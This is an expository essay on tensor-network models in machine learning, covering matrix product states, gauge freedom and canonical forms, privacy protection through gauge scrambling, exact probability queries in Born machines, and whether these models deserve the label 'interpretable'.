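# Interpretability of tensor-network models: the case for it and the lack of a standard measure

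## What tensor networks are and why they are called interpretable

A tensor network represents one very large array of numbers as many small arrays that share indices. Physicists developed the method to describe quantum systems of many particles, because the size of a full description grows exponentially with the number of particles. Numerical analysts independently developed much the same constructions. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also trained tensor networks directly on data and used them to shrink the layers of ordinary neural networks. Many of these researchers consider tensor networks more interpretable than neural networks, but they mean different things by "interpretable", and some of their claims are much easier to establish than others.

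### From matrices to chains

In this literature, a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index and a matrix has two. A table with one number for every combination of answers to ten yes/no questions is a tensor with ten indices, one per question. Each index takes two values, so the table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. With 784 questions, one for each pixel of an image in MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits), the table would have about 10²³⁶ entries, too many for any computer to store.

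Contraction is the operation that joins tensors. Where two tensors share an index, one multiplies the matching entries and sums over all values of that index. Matrix multiplication is the familiar case:

$$C_{ik} = \sum_j A_{ij} B_{jk}$$

The shared index $j$ disappears, and the free indices $i$ and $k$ remain. The same rule works for tensors with more indices. A tensor network consists of small tensors, called cores, together with a graph that specifies which indices to contract. An index that joins two cores is a bond index, and the number of values it can take is its bond dimension.

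The simplest useful network is a chain with one core per feature. Physicists call it a matrix product state, or MPS, and numerical analysts call it a tensor train. For the ten questions it reads

$$W_{s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{10}} = \sum_{\alpha_1,\ldots,\alpha_9} A^{(1)}_{s_1\alpha_1} A^{(2)}_{\alpha_1 s_2 \alpha_2} \cdots A^{(10)}_{\alpha_9 s_{10}}$$

where each $s$ is the answer to one question and each $\alpha$ is a bond index. Let every bond dimension be 4. To read off one entry of the big table, fix the ten answers. Each middle core then reduces to an ordinary 4×4 matrix (it holds one matrix for "yes" and another for "no"), the first core reduces to a row of four numbers and the last to a column of four. Multiply them in order and a single number comes out.

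The two end cores hold 2×4 = 8 numbers each and the eight middle cores hold 4×2×4 = 32 each, for a total of 272, compared with 1,024 in the full table. The gap widens quickly because the table doubles with each added feature, while the chain grows in proportion to the number of features. With 784 pixels and the same bond dimension, the chain has 25,040 numbers.

The chain saves numbers by limiting which tables it can represent. With bond dimension 1, every entry of the table is a plain product of ten numbers, one per question, so the answer to one question never changes the effect of another. Even a table for two questions that holds 1 when the answers agree and 0 when they differ needs bond dimension 2, because it is the 2×2 identity matrix. In general, the more the left part of the chain depends on the right part, the larger the bond between them has to be. An arbitrary table for ten questions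 needs a bond dimension of 32 in the middle, and the exact chain then has 2,728 numbers, more than the table itself. *Tensor Networks Meet Neural Networks* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the benefit as conditional on suitable low-rank structure in the target. In practice, one builds a chain from a given tensor by repeated singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple pieces ranked by size. Dropping the smallest pieces lowers the bond dimension and introduces an error that depends on their size.

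Cores can also be arranged in a tree, which combines features in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on up to a single core. Features far apart in the list are then only a few steps apart in the network. Like a chain, a tree has no loops, so contracting it exactly takes little computation. A matrix product operator, or MPO, is a chain whose cores each have two outer indices, one for an input and one for an output, so the whole chain represents a matrix. A 1,024×1,024 matrix has 1,048,576 entries. With its row and column indices each split into ten binary indices, an MPO of bond dimension 4 has 544. Engineers use MPOs to replace the large weight matrices of neural networks, usually with far less compression. *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues, 2026) reports reductions by factors of 7 to 40 for several kinds of layer.

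Besides saving storage, a tensor network makes it easy to sum the table's entries. To sum all 1,024, one can add the "yes" and "no" matrices within each core and multiply the ten results, instead of computing each entry. This takes nine matrix products, and the total is exact because multiplication distributes over addition. To sum only the entries where the third answer is "yes", one keeps the "yes" matrix in the third core and adds the pairs in the others. The same procedure works for 784 features, which give 10²³⁶ cases. Ordinary neural networks generally have no such shortcut, and much of the case for interpretability starts from this difference.

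### Turning data into tensors

Real inputs are rarely yes/no answers. Stoudenmire and Schwab (2016), in *Supervised Learning With Quantum-Inspired Tensor Networks*, one of the first works to train an MPS as a classifier, dealt with this through a feature map, a fixed rule that turns each input value into a small vector. For a pixel $x$ that runs from 0 (white) to 1 (black), their rule is

$$\phi(x) = \left(\cos\tfrac{\pi x}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\pi x}{2}\right)$$

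A white pixel becomes the vector (1, 0), a black pixel becomes (0, 1), and a grey pixel becomes a blend of the two with length one. The tensor product of these vectors, $\Phi(\mathbf{x})$, has one binary index per pixel. For each digit, the model multiplies $\Phi(\mathbf{x})$ entry by entry with a weight tensor $W$ of the same shape and sums the results to get a score, $f(\mathbf{x}) = W \cdot \Phi(\mathbf{x})$. It predicts the digit whose score is largest in magnitude. The model never builds $W$ or $\Phi(\mathbf{x})$ in full. It stores the weights as a chain of smaller tensors, called cores, and contracts each pixel's vector with its own core.

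This model is linear in $\Phi$, yet it can be strongly nonlinear in the pixels. Two pixels are enough to see why. Let $W$ have the entry 1 for "white, black" and for "black, white", and 0 for the other two combinations. Then

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \cos\tfrac{\pi x_1}{2}\sin\tfrac{\pi x_2}{2} + \sin\tfrac{\pi x_1}{2}\cos\tfrac{\pi x_2}{2} = \sin\tfrac{\pi (x_1+x_2)}{2}$$

The score is 1 when exactly one pixel is black and 0 when both are white or both are black. No weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives these scores. The nonlinearity comes from the products in $\Phi$, which are computed before the weights are applied.

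For purely black-and-white images, exactly one entry of $\Phi$ is non-zero, so the score of an image is a single entry of $W$, and an unrestricted $W$ could give any score to any image. With grey levels, the score can vary with one pixel's value $x$ only as $a\cos(\pi x/2) + b\sin(\pi x/2)$ when all other pixels are held fixed. Limiting the bond dimension restricts the model further. Stoudenmire and Schwab shrank the MNIST images to 14×14 pixels and found a test error of about 5% at bond dimension 10, 2% at 20 and 0.97% at 120.

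Stoudenmire and Schwab also made an early claim about interpretation. One can rewrite the trained chain so that the cores on either side of a central core act as projections. The feature map produces the huge tensor $\Phi$, the side cores compress it to at most $m^2$ numbers, where $m$ is the bond dimension, and the central core turns those numbers into scores. Training has in effect selected a limited set of features, and Stoudenmire and Schwab suggest that this structure helps in determining "which features the model actually uses". At bond dimension 120 there are up to 14,400 such features, compared with about 10⁵⁹ entries in $\Phi$. But each feature is a weighted mixture of products of many pixel values, and nothing in the construction makes it resemble a stroke or a loop. Stoudenmire and Schwab liken the picture to the usual account of the hidden layer in a shallow neural network, so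 if tensor networks are easier to interpret than neural networks, the reason must be something other than that they learn features.

### Three kinds of model

The Stoudenmire–Schwab classifier is a native tensor-network model, meaning that everything after the feature map is a single tensor network and is trained in that form. Exact summation therefore applies to the whole model.

A tensorised neural network keeps the architecture of an ordinary network but replaces some of its weight matrices with MPOs or similar factorisations. Between layers, it still applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, which is not a tensor-algebra operation. Valverde and colleagues point out that the computer must rebuild the dense tensor before this step, and they call finding a tensor form for such nonlinearities probably the most important open technical problem for wider adoption. Most work on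 tensorised networks has focused on compression, and Wang and colleagues describe interpretability as "largely underexplored" in their survey of these models.

Polynomial networks take a different way out and drop the awkward nonlinearity altogether. The main example is the bilinear layer, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices $W$ and $V$ and then multiplies the two results together entry by entry. Its $k$-th output is

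$$g_k(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i,j} W_{ki} V_{kj}\, x_i x_j$$

so the products $W_{ki}V_{kj}$ form a tensor with three indices that determines the layer completely. Nothing requires this tensor to be a chain of cores. What it shares with the native models is that the function is available as algebra in the weights, without running the network on any data. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, report that such layers perform competitively and that their weights show interpretable low-rank structure in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling.

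The literature does not always distinguish between these models. Valverde and colleagues use the abbreviation TNN for native models, while Wang and colleagues use it for neural networks with tensor-network parts. The distinction matters because an advantage shown for a native model may not hold for a neural network factorised after training. Valverde and colleagues make this point about the benefits they derive from gauge freedom (the freedom to change the cores without changing what the network computes), and add that the literature frequently overlooks the distinction.

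### Why neural networks are called opaque

A typical neural network layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, for instance by setting negative numbers to zero. This second step keeps a stack of layers from collapsing into a single matrix, but it zeroes different numbers for different inputs, so the matrix that effectively acts on the data changes with the input. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), a paper on bilinear layers, gives this as the reason interpretability researchers have historically treated layers with this kind of nonlinearity as irreducible. Much recent work instead studies the activations a network produces on a data set, so it is unclear how far the findings hold for other data.

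Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* that size alone can also make a model opaque, when too many of its elements matter for anyone to follow the calculation in a reasonable time. They rate twelve families of methods for interpretability on a five-point scale, with neural networks at 1 and linear regression at 5. The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, but they fairly reflect how researchers in the field talk about interpretability.

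Such rankings depend on a distinction between intrinsic and post hoc interpretability. A model is intrinsically interpretable if its own workings explain its output, as the weights of a small linear regression do. Post hoc methods are applied to a finished model. Some map the pixels to which the output is most sensitive, and others fit a simpler model to the original's outputs. The simpler model works differently inside, so it can explain the original incorrectly.

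However, a model's type does not tell us much about whether it is interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A compact neural network may be easier to follow than a linear model with enough inputs or a deep enough decision tree. The same argument applies to tensor networks, because a chain of 272 numbers and a chain of a hundred million belong to the same family.

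### The "white-box" argument

The physicists Ran and Su (2023) make the fullest case for tensor networks in *Tensor network for interpretable and efficient quantum-inspired machine learning*. They argue that deep neural networks perform well but are so nonlinear that a rigorous mathematical understanding of them is unlikely, and that explanations of them are usually post hoc. Classical probabilistic models, such as Bayesian networks, are "white boxes" that people can reason about statistically, but they perform much worse. Ran and Su propose tensor networks as a way to combine interpretability with good performance.

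Tensor networks are efficient because of their parameter count, but the claim that they are interpretable rests on quantum theory. A trained MPS has the mathematical form of a quantum state, so the Born rule, which physicists use to turn such a state into probabilities, applies to it directly. One can then compute the probability of a whole sample, of one feature alone, or of one feature given the others. Quantum information theory also provides measures of how strongly one feature depends on the rest. Results known as area laws describe which states a network of modest bond dimension can represent. Broadly, these are states in which the dependence between a region and its surroundings grows with the size of the region's boundary rather than its volume. The feature map is nonlinear, but Ran and Su argue that this does no harm in principle, since everything after it can be linear. They conclude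 that such models can match or exceed classical probabilistic models in interpretability.

Ran and Su themselves call universal characterisations of interpretability "still controversial". A table in their review links tensor-network methods to efficiency and interpretability, using colour to distinguish links with solid evidence from those that are disputed or have only preliminary results. They also say that a systematic framework for interpretability based on quantum physics needs significantly more work.

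Ran and Su define interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision, but they then describe quantities that a computer can calculate. Whether those quantities help a person is an empirical question that theory from physics cannot answer. The area laws, for example, concern what a network can represent, not why it classified a particular image as a 7. By Ran and Su's own figures, an MPS that generates MNIST digits accurately also has about 10⁸ parameters, which is far fewer than 10²³⁶ but still far more than anyone could read.

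People who repeat the claim tend to leave out the reservations. *The Quest for Transparency* (Aizpurua, 2024), a company article, presents Multiverse Computing's MPS model for detecting cyberattacks as a "white box" with "incomparable interpretability". Valverde and colleagues also count interpretability among the strengths of tensor networks, though they concede that the field has no standard metrics for it.

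### Three things "interpretable" can mean

The word "interpretable" covers at least three different properties, and Lipton's medical example helps to distinguish them. A model trained to predict death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But using the model to decide who needed care first would have given asthma patients lower priority. Suppose the model had been a native tensor network.

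The model might be interpretable in the sense that one can query it exactly. Contracting the network would give its probability of death with and without asthma, summed over every combination of the other features, with no sampling error. The answer would be correct about the model, and it would reveal the odd result to anyone who thought to run the query.

A tensor network might also be interpretable in the sense that its individual parts, such as the core for asthma or a particular value of a bond index, have meanings of their own. Lipton calls this decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A model that answers queries exactly may still lack this property, because it can return perfect probabilities from cores that mean nothing individually. Gauge freedom gives some reason to expect such cores.

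A model might also be interpretable in the sense that a person can understand it. Under Lipton's strictest version, simulatability, a person must be able to work through the whole calculation by hand in reasonable time. That might be possible for a very small chain, but it would not be for a large one. A looser version requires only that the person understand why the model answers as it does and when to distrust it. For the pneumonia model, that meant knowing how hospitals treat patients with asthma, which nobody could have learned by contracting the cores.

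## Why the individual cores have no fixed meaning

A trained chain of any size is difficult to interpret core by core because gauge freedom allows infinitely many different sets of cores to compute exactly the same function.

### One function, many sets of cores

Let two neighbouring cores be the matrices $A$ and $B$. The rest of the network depends on them only through their product, and for any invertible matrix $G$,

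$$AB = A\,(G G^{-1})\,B = (AG)(G^{-1}B)$$

One can therefore replace $A$ with $AG$ and $B$ with $G^{-1}B$ without changing a single output. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad G = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new cores are

$$AG = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad G^{-1}B = \begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

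Neither matrix is diagonal, but their product is still the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, so its singular values are still 3 and 1.

The product can be read as a table for two yes/no questions, with 3 for "yes, yes", 1 for "no, no" and 0 elsewhere. In the original cores, the bond index is easy to interpret because its first value corresponds to "yes" and its second to "no". In the new cores, a "yes" to the first question gives the row (1, 1) and a "no" gives (0, 1). The second entry is 1 in both rows, so someone inspecting this core would conclude that the second bond value has nothing to do with the first question.

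Scores computed from raw cores have the same defect. Half of the eight entries in the original pair are zero, but only a quarter in the new pair, so a sparsity score would rate the original pair as simpler even though both describe the same function. Weight size is also unreliable, because with $G = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ the first bond value looks a hundred times as important as the second in one core and negligible in the next. With the earlier $G$, even the singular values of a single core change, from 1 and 1 for $A$ to about 1.62 and 0.62 for $AG$, and only those of the product stay the same.

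In a longer chain, every bond has its own $G$. The ten-question chain of bond dimension 4 has nine bonds, and at each one $G$ can be any invertible 4×4 matrix, which has 16 free numbers. The nine matrices have 144 free numbers in total, and the chain stores 272 numbers, so more than half of its degrees of freedom reflect a choice among equivalent descriptions. In a trained model, the starting values and the training algorithm determine that choice.

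### Canonical forms for chains and trees

The usual remedy is a rule that picks one set of cores. For a chain, the rule uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as $USV^{T}$. Here $U$ and $V$ each have perpendicular columns of length one, and $S$ is diagonal with the singular values in descending order.

1. Write the first core as a matrix with a row for each answer and a column for each bond value, and decompose it. Keep $U$ as the new first core and multiply $SV^{T}$ into the second.
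2. Write the second core as a matrix with a row for each pair of incoming bond value and answer. Decompose it, keep $U$, and pass the rest on. Continue up to some chosen core, the centre.
3. Work inwards from the other end in the same way, keeping $V^{T}$ each time and passing the rest towards the centre.
4. Decompose the centre itself to obtain the singular values at the bond next to it.

Every core except the centre now preserves lengths, so none of them can contain a factor of 100 that its neighbour cancels. The singular values computed in the last step, without building the entire table, are therefore those of that table cut in two at that bond. *Tensor network methods for non-perturbative dynamics of open quantum systems* (2026) describes this "mixed" form, along with a variant due to the physicist Guifré Vidal that writes the singular values explicitly on every bond. For the two-question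 example, Vidal's variant gives the identity, then diag(3, 1), then the identity again, up to signs, whichever $G$ one started from.

Trees work the same way, with the decompositions running from the leaves towards the centre. According to *The Tensor Networks Anthology* (2017), the canonical form of a loop-free network also minimizes the dimensions of all its bonds simultaneously.

Canonical cores are still somewhat ambiguous. One can flip the sign of any column of $U$ together with the matching column of $V$, so the sign of an entry in a canonical core has no meaning by itself. Repeated singular values leave much more freedom. The earlier "answers agree" table for two questions, the 2×2 identity matrix, has singular values 1 and 1. It equals $RR^{T}$ for every rotation $R$, so any rotation can be its first core. In practice, nearly equal singular values are also a problem. A tiny change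 in the table can then turn the singular vectors by a large angle, so two training runs that arrive at almost the same function can end with very different canonical cores.

A canonical form also uses perpendicular directions because they are mathematically convenient. If two overlapping groups of symptoms drive a medical prediction, the singular vectors will generally mix the two groups.

### Networks with loops

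Cutting one bond of a chain or tree separates the network into two parts, so each bond has a matrix to decompose. In a ring or a grid, the two ends of a cut bond remain connected by another route. No single bond then corresponds to a division of the features, and Valverde and colleagues note that one cannot in general define an exact centre. Physicists have developed several workarounds. For example, *Gauge fixing, canonical forms and optimal truncations in tensor networks* (Evenbly, 2018) gives a method for fixing the gauge in arbitrary networks and a measure of the correlations that run around closed loops.

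Acuaviva, Makam and colleagues (2022), in *The minimal canonical form of a tensor network*, proposed a different rule for networks that repeat one core across a ring or a grid of any dimension. Among all equivalent cores, take the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum. The search has to include limits, as one of their examples shows. Consider a ring in which each core holds one matrix for "yes" and one for "no":

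$$M_{\text{yes}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad M_{\text{no}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For a ring of any length, the resulting table holds 1 when all answers agree and 0 otherwise. The diagonal matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) give the same table, but no invertible $G$ turns the first pair into this second pair. Choosing $G = \mathrm{diag}(1/\varepsilon, 1)$ shrinks the first pair's off-diagonal entries to $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the first pair approaches the second, and the sum of its squared entries falls from 4 towards 2.

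Acuaviva and colleagues prove that every core has a minimal form, unique up to unitary matrices (rotations, if the numbers are real) on the bonds. For grids, this was the first rigorous canonical form to cover every core. No algorithm can decide, for every core, whether the grids built from it are zero at all sizes, so no computable form can match cores whenever their grids agree. Under their definition, two cores have the same minimal form exactly when they agree on every permitted way of joining copies, including arrangements that are not ordinary grids. The gain for interpretation is modest, because an arbitrary rotation on each bond can still scramble the meaning of individual bond values. Fixing the rotation would take a further rule.

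### A decomposition with nearly unique parts

The CP decomposition (for "canonical polyadic") does much better on uniqueness. It writes a tensor as a sum of $R$ plain products:

$$T_{ijk} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{ir}\, b_{jr}\, c_{kr}$$

This amounts to a chain whose middle core contains only diagonal matrices, and most choices of $G$ would destroy the diagonal pattern. Fixing the third index at $k$ gives a matrix $T_k = A D_k B^{T}$, where $D_k$ is diagonal. If all these matrices are square and invertible, then

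$$T_1 T_2^{-1} = A\, D_1 D_2^{-1} A^{-1}$$

The columns of $A$ are therefore eigenvectors of a matrix that one can compute from the table alone. If the diagonal entries of $D_1D_2^{-1}$ are all different, the table determines those columns up to order and scale.

Kruskal's condition, from 1977, covers many more cases. Let $k_A$ be the largest number such that every set of $k_A$ columns of $A$ is linearly independent, and define $k_B$ and $k_C$ likewise. If

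$$k_A + k_B + k_C \ge 2R + 2$$

then the factors are unique except that one can reorder the terms and rescale the vectors within a term, provided the scale factors multiply to 1. For two questions, the "answers agree" table had a whole circle of equally good descriptions. For three questions, the "all answers agree" table has $R = 2$ and all three numbers equal to 2, so the condition holds (6 ≥ 6). Its two terms can only be "all yes" and "all no". The canonical chain for the same table still has repeated singular values on both bonds, and so still allows rotations.

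CP also has drawbacks, which help explain why chains and trees are popular anyway. For example, the table that holds 1 when exactly one of ten answers is "yes" and 0 otherwise fits in a chain of bond dimension 2 but needs ten CP terms. Two terms can approximate it as closely as one likes, but only with enormous entries that almost cancel, which makes them too hard to interpret. Uniqueness ensures that two people who decompose the same table exactly get the same factors, but it doesn't guarantee that a factor matches any human concept.

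### Hiding training data in the gauge

The freedom that makes cores hard to read is also useful for protecting privacy. In *Privacy-preserving machine learning with tensor networks*, Pozas-Kerstjens, Hernández-Santana and colleagues (2022) start from a way that ordinary neural networks leak information about their training data. If a feature irrelevant to the task equals +1 in every training example, training cancels its influence by pushing its weight and the accompanying bias towards opposite signs, or towards the same sign if the feature always equals −1. Anyone who sees the parameters can then work out the feature's value in the training data.

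They tested this on COVID-19 records, training neural networks and small chains to predict the outcome of an infection. One input, whether the date of the record was odd or even, was irrelevant to the outcome. The attacker studied many trained models, then tried to tell from a new model's parameters whether odd or even dates had been more common in its training data. When 80% of the dates were of one kind, the attack succeeded about 78% of the time on both neural networks and raw chains. Putting the chains into the canonical form based on singular values cut this to about 56%. Randomising the remaining signs as well made the attack no better than guessing.

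The chains made the same predictions throughout, so the attacker's whole advantage came from numbers that don't affect the predictions. This is good evidence that the problem with raw cores occurs in trained models, where the cores contain details of how training went, mixed in with the function it produced.

Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues also prove that a canonical form with no remaining ambiguity depends only on the function, so an attacker who sees its parameters can learn nothing that they could not learn by querying the model. The paper constructs such a form for chains, using entries of the table at selected positions instead of singular values.

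The guarantee does not cover what an attacker can learn by querying the model. In *Tensorization of Neural Networks for Improved Privacy and Interpretability*, Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García (2025) trained networks to classify voices as male or female, then tested whether an attacker could infer if English or Canadian accents had predominated in the training data. A simple attack on the networks' parameters was right almost every time. The researchers then rebuilt each network as a single chain from its outputs and inserted random rotations on the bonds, after which the same attack did no better than chance (50%). Attacks that only queried the chains still worked to some extent, because accent also affected the classifications. An attacker who has the scrambled cores can run those queries too, or can undo the rotations by computing a canonical form. The 50% result therefore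 applies to one simple attack on the raw parameters and is not a limit on what can be learned from the cores.

### Obscured and interpretable at once

The same model can be described as both private and interpretable because scrambling the gauge hides only the parameters. Any quantity computed by contracting the whole network is the same for every choice of $G$, including predictions, probabilities for any subset of features, and the singular values across a cut. A hospital could still query the pneumonia model about asthma, but it would learn nothing from inspecting the asthma core.

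Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026), in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, tried this combination on a medical task. They started with LORIS, a public logistic regression model that predicts how cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. A logistic regression has one readable weight per feature, with no gauge freedom to obscure it. The researchers recovered LORIS's parameters through its public web page and identified its training cohort with high confidence. On models that they trained for the same task, they could detect even a cohort of 35 patients. They then converted such models into chains of 22 cores and randomised the gauge. Attacks on the parameters then did no better than guessing, while accuracy stayed close to the original. The chains still gave exact marginal and conditional distributions, so doctors could,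 for instance, fix the cancer type and obtain a model for that type without retraining.

Privacy and interpretability are compatible only if "interpretable" means that one can query the model, because randomising the gauge deliberately destroys any meaning the individual cores might have had. An attacker can also use exact queries about the model's statistics, so a model that supports more of them may reveal more about the people in its training data.

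Valverde and colleagues warn that guarantees from gauge freedom need not carry over to networks factorised after training. Suppose an engineer replaces the trained weight matrix of a single layer with an MPO. Scrambling the MPO's cores hides little, because anyone can contract them to recover the matrix, or a close approximation, along with any traces training left in it. The engineer cannot scramble the matrix itself in the same way, because the nonlinear step between layers acts on each number separately and rules out most choices of $G$. Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García likewise say that factorising layer by layer does not bring the privacy or interpretability of a single tensor network. Their method avoids the problem by turning the whole network into one chain. The guarantee then applies to the chain, and an explanation of the chain explains the original network only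 as far as the two agree.

### Choices that no canonical form removes

Canonical forms make the description unique once someone has settled on a network. Three earlier decisions also affect what one finds there.

One reason the individual cores have no fixed meaning is that they depend on the order of the features. Suppose a table covers four yes/no questions and holds 1 when the first answer equals the third and the second equals the fourth, and 0 otherwise. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the middle bond needs dimension 4 and has four equal singular values. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4, the matching questions sit side by side and the middle bond needs only dimension 1. With ten such pairs, the middle bond needs dimension 1,024 if the order puts the two members of every pair in opposite halves of the chain, and 1 if it keeps each pair together in the same half. Any measure of dependence between the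 two halves would fall from its maximum to zero, although the function is the same.

No ordering of an image's pixels suits a chain well. If a chain takes a 28×28 image row by row, horizontal neighbours stay together, but each pixel is 28 places away from the one directly below it. In the 2025 study by Pareja Monturiol and colleagues, the predictions of chains rebuilt from neural networks differed from the networks' own on about 21% of small MNIST images, compared with 0.5% of artificial bars-and-stripes images of the same size. They attribute the poor result partly to the mismatch between a two-dimensional image and a one-dimensional chain, though MNIST is also the harder task, with ten classes and grey pixels. The output index also needs a place in the chain, and they put it in the middle because its distance from each feature can affect which correlations the model captures.

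The choice of graph matters for a similar reason. *Minimality of Tree Tensor Network Ranks* (Jovcheva, Seynnaeve and Vannieuwenhoven, 2025) defines minimal bond dimensions relative to a given tree, so whether a table has small bond dimensions depends on the tree. Another tree divides the features into different groups and may need much larger bond dimensions for the same table.

Finally, the cores depend on the feature map. Suppose each feature $x$ enters as the vector $(1, x)$ and the model computes $3 + x_1x_2$. The weight table is diag(3, 1), and the constant term has the larger singular value. If both features are instead recorded in units ten times as large, each value is a tenth of what it was, and the same predictions require the table diag(3, 100). The interaction between the features now has the larger singular value. Canonicalising the cores cannot undo this, since the singular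 values themselves have changed.

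## Exact probabilities from a trained model

Contracting a whole chain gives the same result in every gauge, so the objections to reading a tensor network's cores don't undermine the claim that one can query the network exactly. This claim applies most fully to chains trained as probability models. Han, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Generative Modeling Using Matrix Product States*, call such a model a Born machine because it obtains its probabilities from the Born rule.

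### From amplitudes to probabilities

The entries of a chain's table can be negative, and a probability cannot. A Born machine therefore treats each entry as an amplitude and squares it:

$$P(\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\Psi(\mathbf{v})^2}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\mathbf{v}} \Psi(\mathbf{v})^2$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is one complete set of answers, $\Psi(\mathbf{v})$ is the entry the chain gives for it, and the normalisation $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the cores to make the observed data as probable as possible.

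Suppose a model of two yes/no questions has these amplitudes, with rows for the first answer, columns for the second, and "yes" before "no":

$$\Psi = \begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{0.4}&\sqrt{0.1}\\ \sqrt{0.1}&\sqrt{0.4}\end{pmatrix}$$

Squaring gives 0.4 for each combination in which the answers agree and 0.1 for each in which they differ. The four values add up to 1, so $Z = 1$. The marginal probability of "yes" to the first question is the sum over both answers to the second, 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the same holds for the second question. Each answer is therefore equally likely to be "yes" or "no", but the two agree with probability 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The conditional probability of a second "yes", given a first "yes", is also 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

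### Contracting two copies of the chain

With many features, there are too many squares to list and add. Adding the "yes" and "no" matrices within each core gives the sum of the plain entries, but squaring that sum does not give the sum of the squares. In the example, the amplitudes add up to about 1.9, and squaring that gives about 3.6 instead of the correct total of 1.

The solution is to lay a second copy of the chain alongside the first and sum over each answer in both copies at once. Let $A_k^s$ be the matrix that core $k$ holds for answer $s$. Starting from $L_0 = 1$, one computes

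$$L_k = \sum_s (A_k^s)^{T} L_{k-1} A_k^s$$

for each core in turn. Every $L_k$ up to the last core is a small square matrix with one row per bond value, and it sums up all combinations of the first $k$ answers. The last step leaves a single number, which is $Z$. With $N$ features of $d$ values each and bond dimension $D$, the cost grows as $NdD^3$. For 784 black-and-white pixels and a bond dimension of 100, that means about three billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. In canonical form even this is unnecessary, because the length-preserving cores cancel against their copies and $Z$ is the sum of the squared entries of the centre.

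To find a marginal, one sweeps inwards from both ends and stops at the feature of interest, leaving its answer unsummed in both copies. The result is that feature's reduced density matrix:

$$\rho_k(s,s') = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\text{other answers}} \Psi(\ldots s \ldots)\,\Psi(\ldots s' \ldots)$$

Its diagonal entries are the probabilities of the feature's values. If one stores the matrices from both sweeps, the marginals of all $N$ features together cost only a few times as much as $Z$. The same construction works for a group of features, but the matrix needs a row for every combination of their values, so it doubles in height and width with each added yes/no question. For the first question in the example,

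$$\rho_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.4\\0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entry, 0.4, depends on the signs of the amplitudes and is not a probability. Changing one √0.1 to −√0.1 makes it 0 without changing any of the probabilities. The same change alters entropies computed from the reduced density matrix, so those entropies depend on more than the model's probabilities.

Computing a conditional probability takes two contractions. To find the probability that the seventh answer is "yes" given that the third is "yes" and the fifth is "no", one keeps only the matching matrix at each of those three cores and contracts the network. One then repeats the calculation with the seventh answer free and divides the first result by the second. Each contraction requires no more computation than $Z$ does.

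To generate a sample, one draws the last answer from its marginal distribution, fixes it, draws the one before it from the resulting conditional distribution, and continues back to the first. Han and colleagues report that the computation per sample is proportional to $ND^2$ for a chain in canonical form, rising to $ND^3$ when some answers are given in advance and the gaps between them must be filled, as in repairing a damaged image. They contrast this with Boltzmann machines, an older family of probability models that usually generate samples through long sequences of small random changes. If both models have memorised a training set perfectly, the chain still produces samples at once, whereas the random changes cannot get from one memorised example to another.

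For real-valued features, integrals replace the sums. The feature map usually has orthonormal components, such as rescaled Legendre polynomials, so that integrating over a feature has the same effect as summing over a yes/no answer. The model gives a probability density, and computing the probability that a value lies within a range requires only one small extra matrix per feature. *On the Approximation Complexity of Matrix Product Operator (MPO) Born Machines* (2026) describes these range queries for a more general kind of Born machine.

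### Why grids lose exactness

The calculation also works for trees, but not for grids. A grid with one core per pixel, called a projected entangled pair state (PEPS), would suit images better than a chain because it keeps vertical neighbours adjacent. However, *Entanglement and tensor network states* (2013) explains that every order of contraction eventually produces a tensor whose number of open bonds grows with the side of the grid. A 28×28 image can leave 28 open bonds in each of the two copies, which means storing about 7×10¹⁶ numbers even with a bond dimension of 2.

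A better contraction order is unlikely to help. *The computational complexity of PEPS* proves that contracting such grids exactly is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest counting problems and has no known efficient algorithm. *Nonstabilizerness of quantum tensor network states is intractable in two dimensions* (2026) notes that this applies to computing the normalisation and local averages, and that the problem is hard for typical grids, not only specially constructed ones. Physicists instead contract a grid row by row and shrink the bonds after each step. This often works well when distant parts are only weakly related, but the answers are approximate. For images, the choice is therefore between a chain or tree, which allows exact calculation, and a grid, which fits the data more naturally.

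### Explaining anomalies

Exact probabilities suit anomaly detection. A Born machine is trained on normal data, events it assigns a low probability are flagged, and the model is then queried to find out why. In *Tensor Networks for Explainable Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (2024 preprint, published in *Neurocomputing* in 2025), Aizpurua, Palmer and Orús applied this method to system logs from the security company CounterCraft. The logs contained 674,704 events from five days, of which 1,007 belonged to reported incidents. They trained a chain with 23 features, such as the user responsible for a process, on the first 70% of the harmless events. On the remaining events, it flagged an average of 83.5% of those linked to incidents and 1.39% of the harmless ones.

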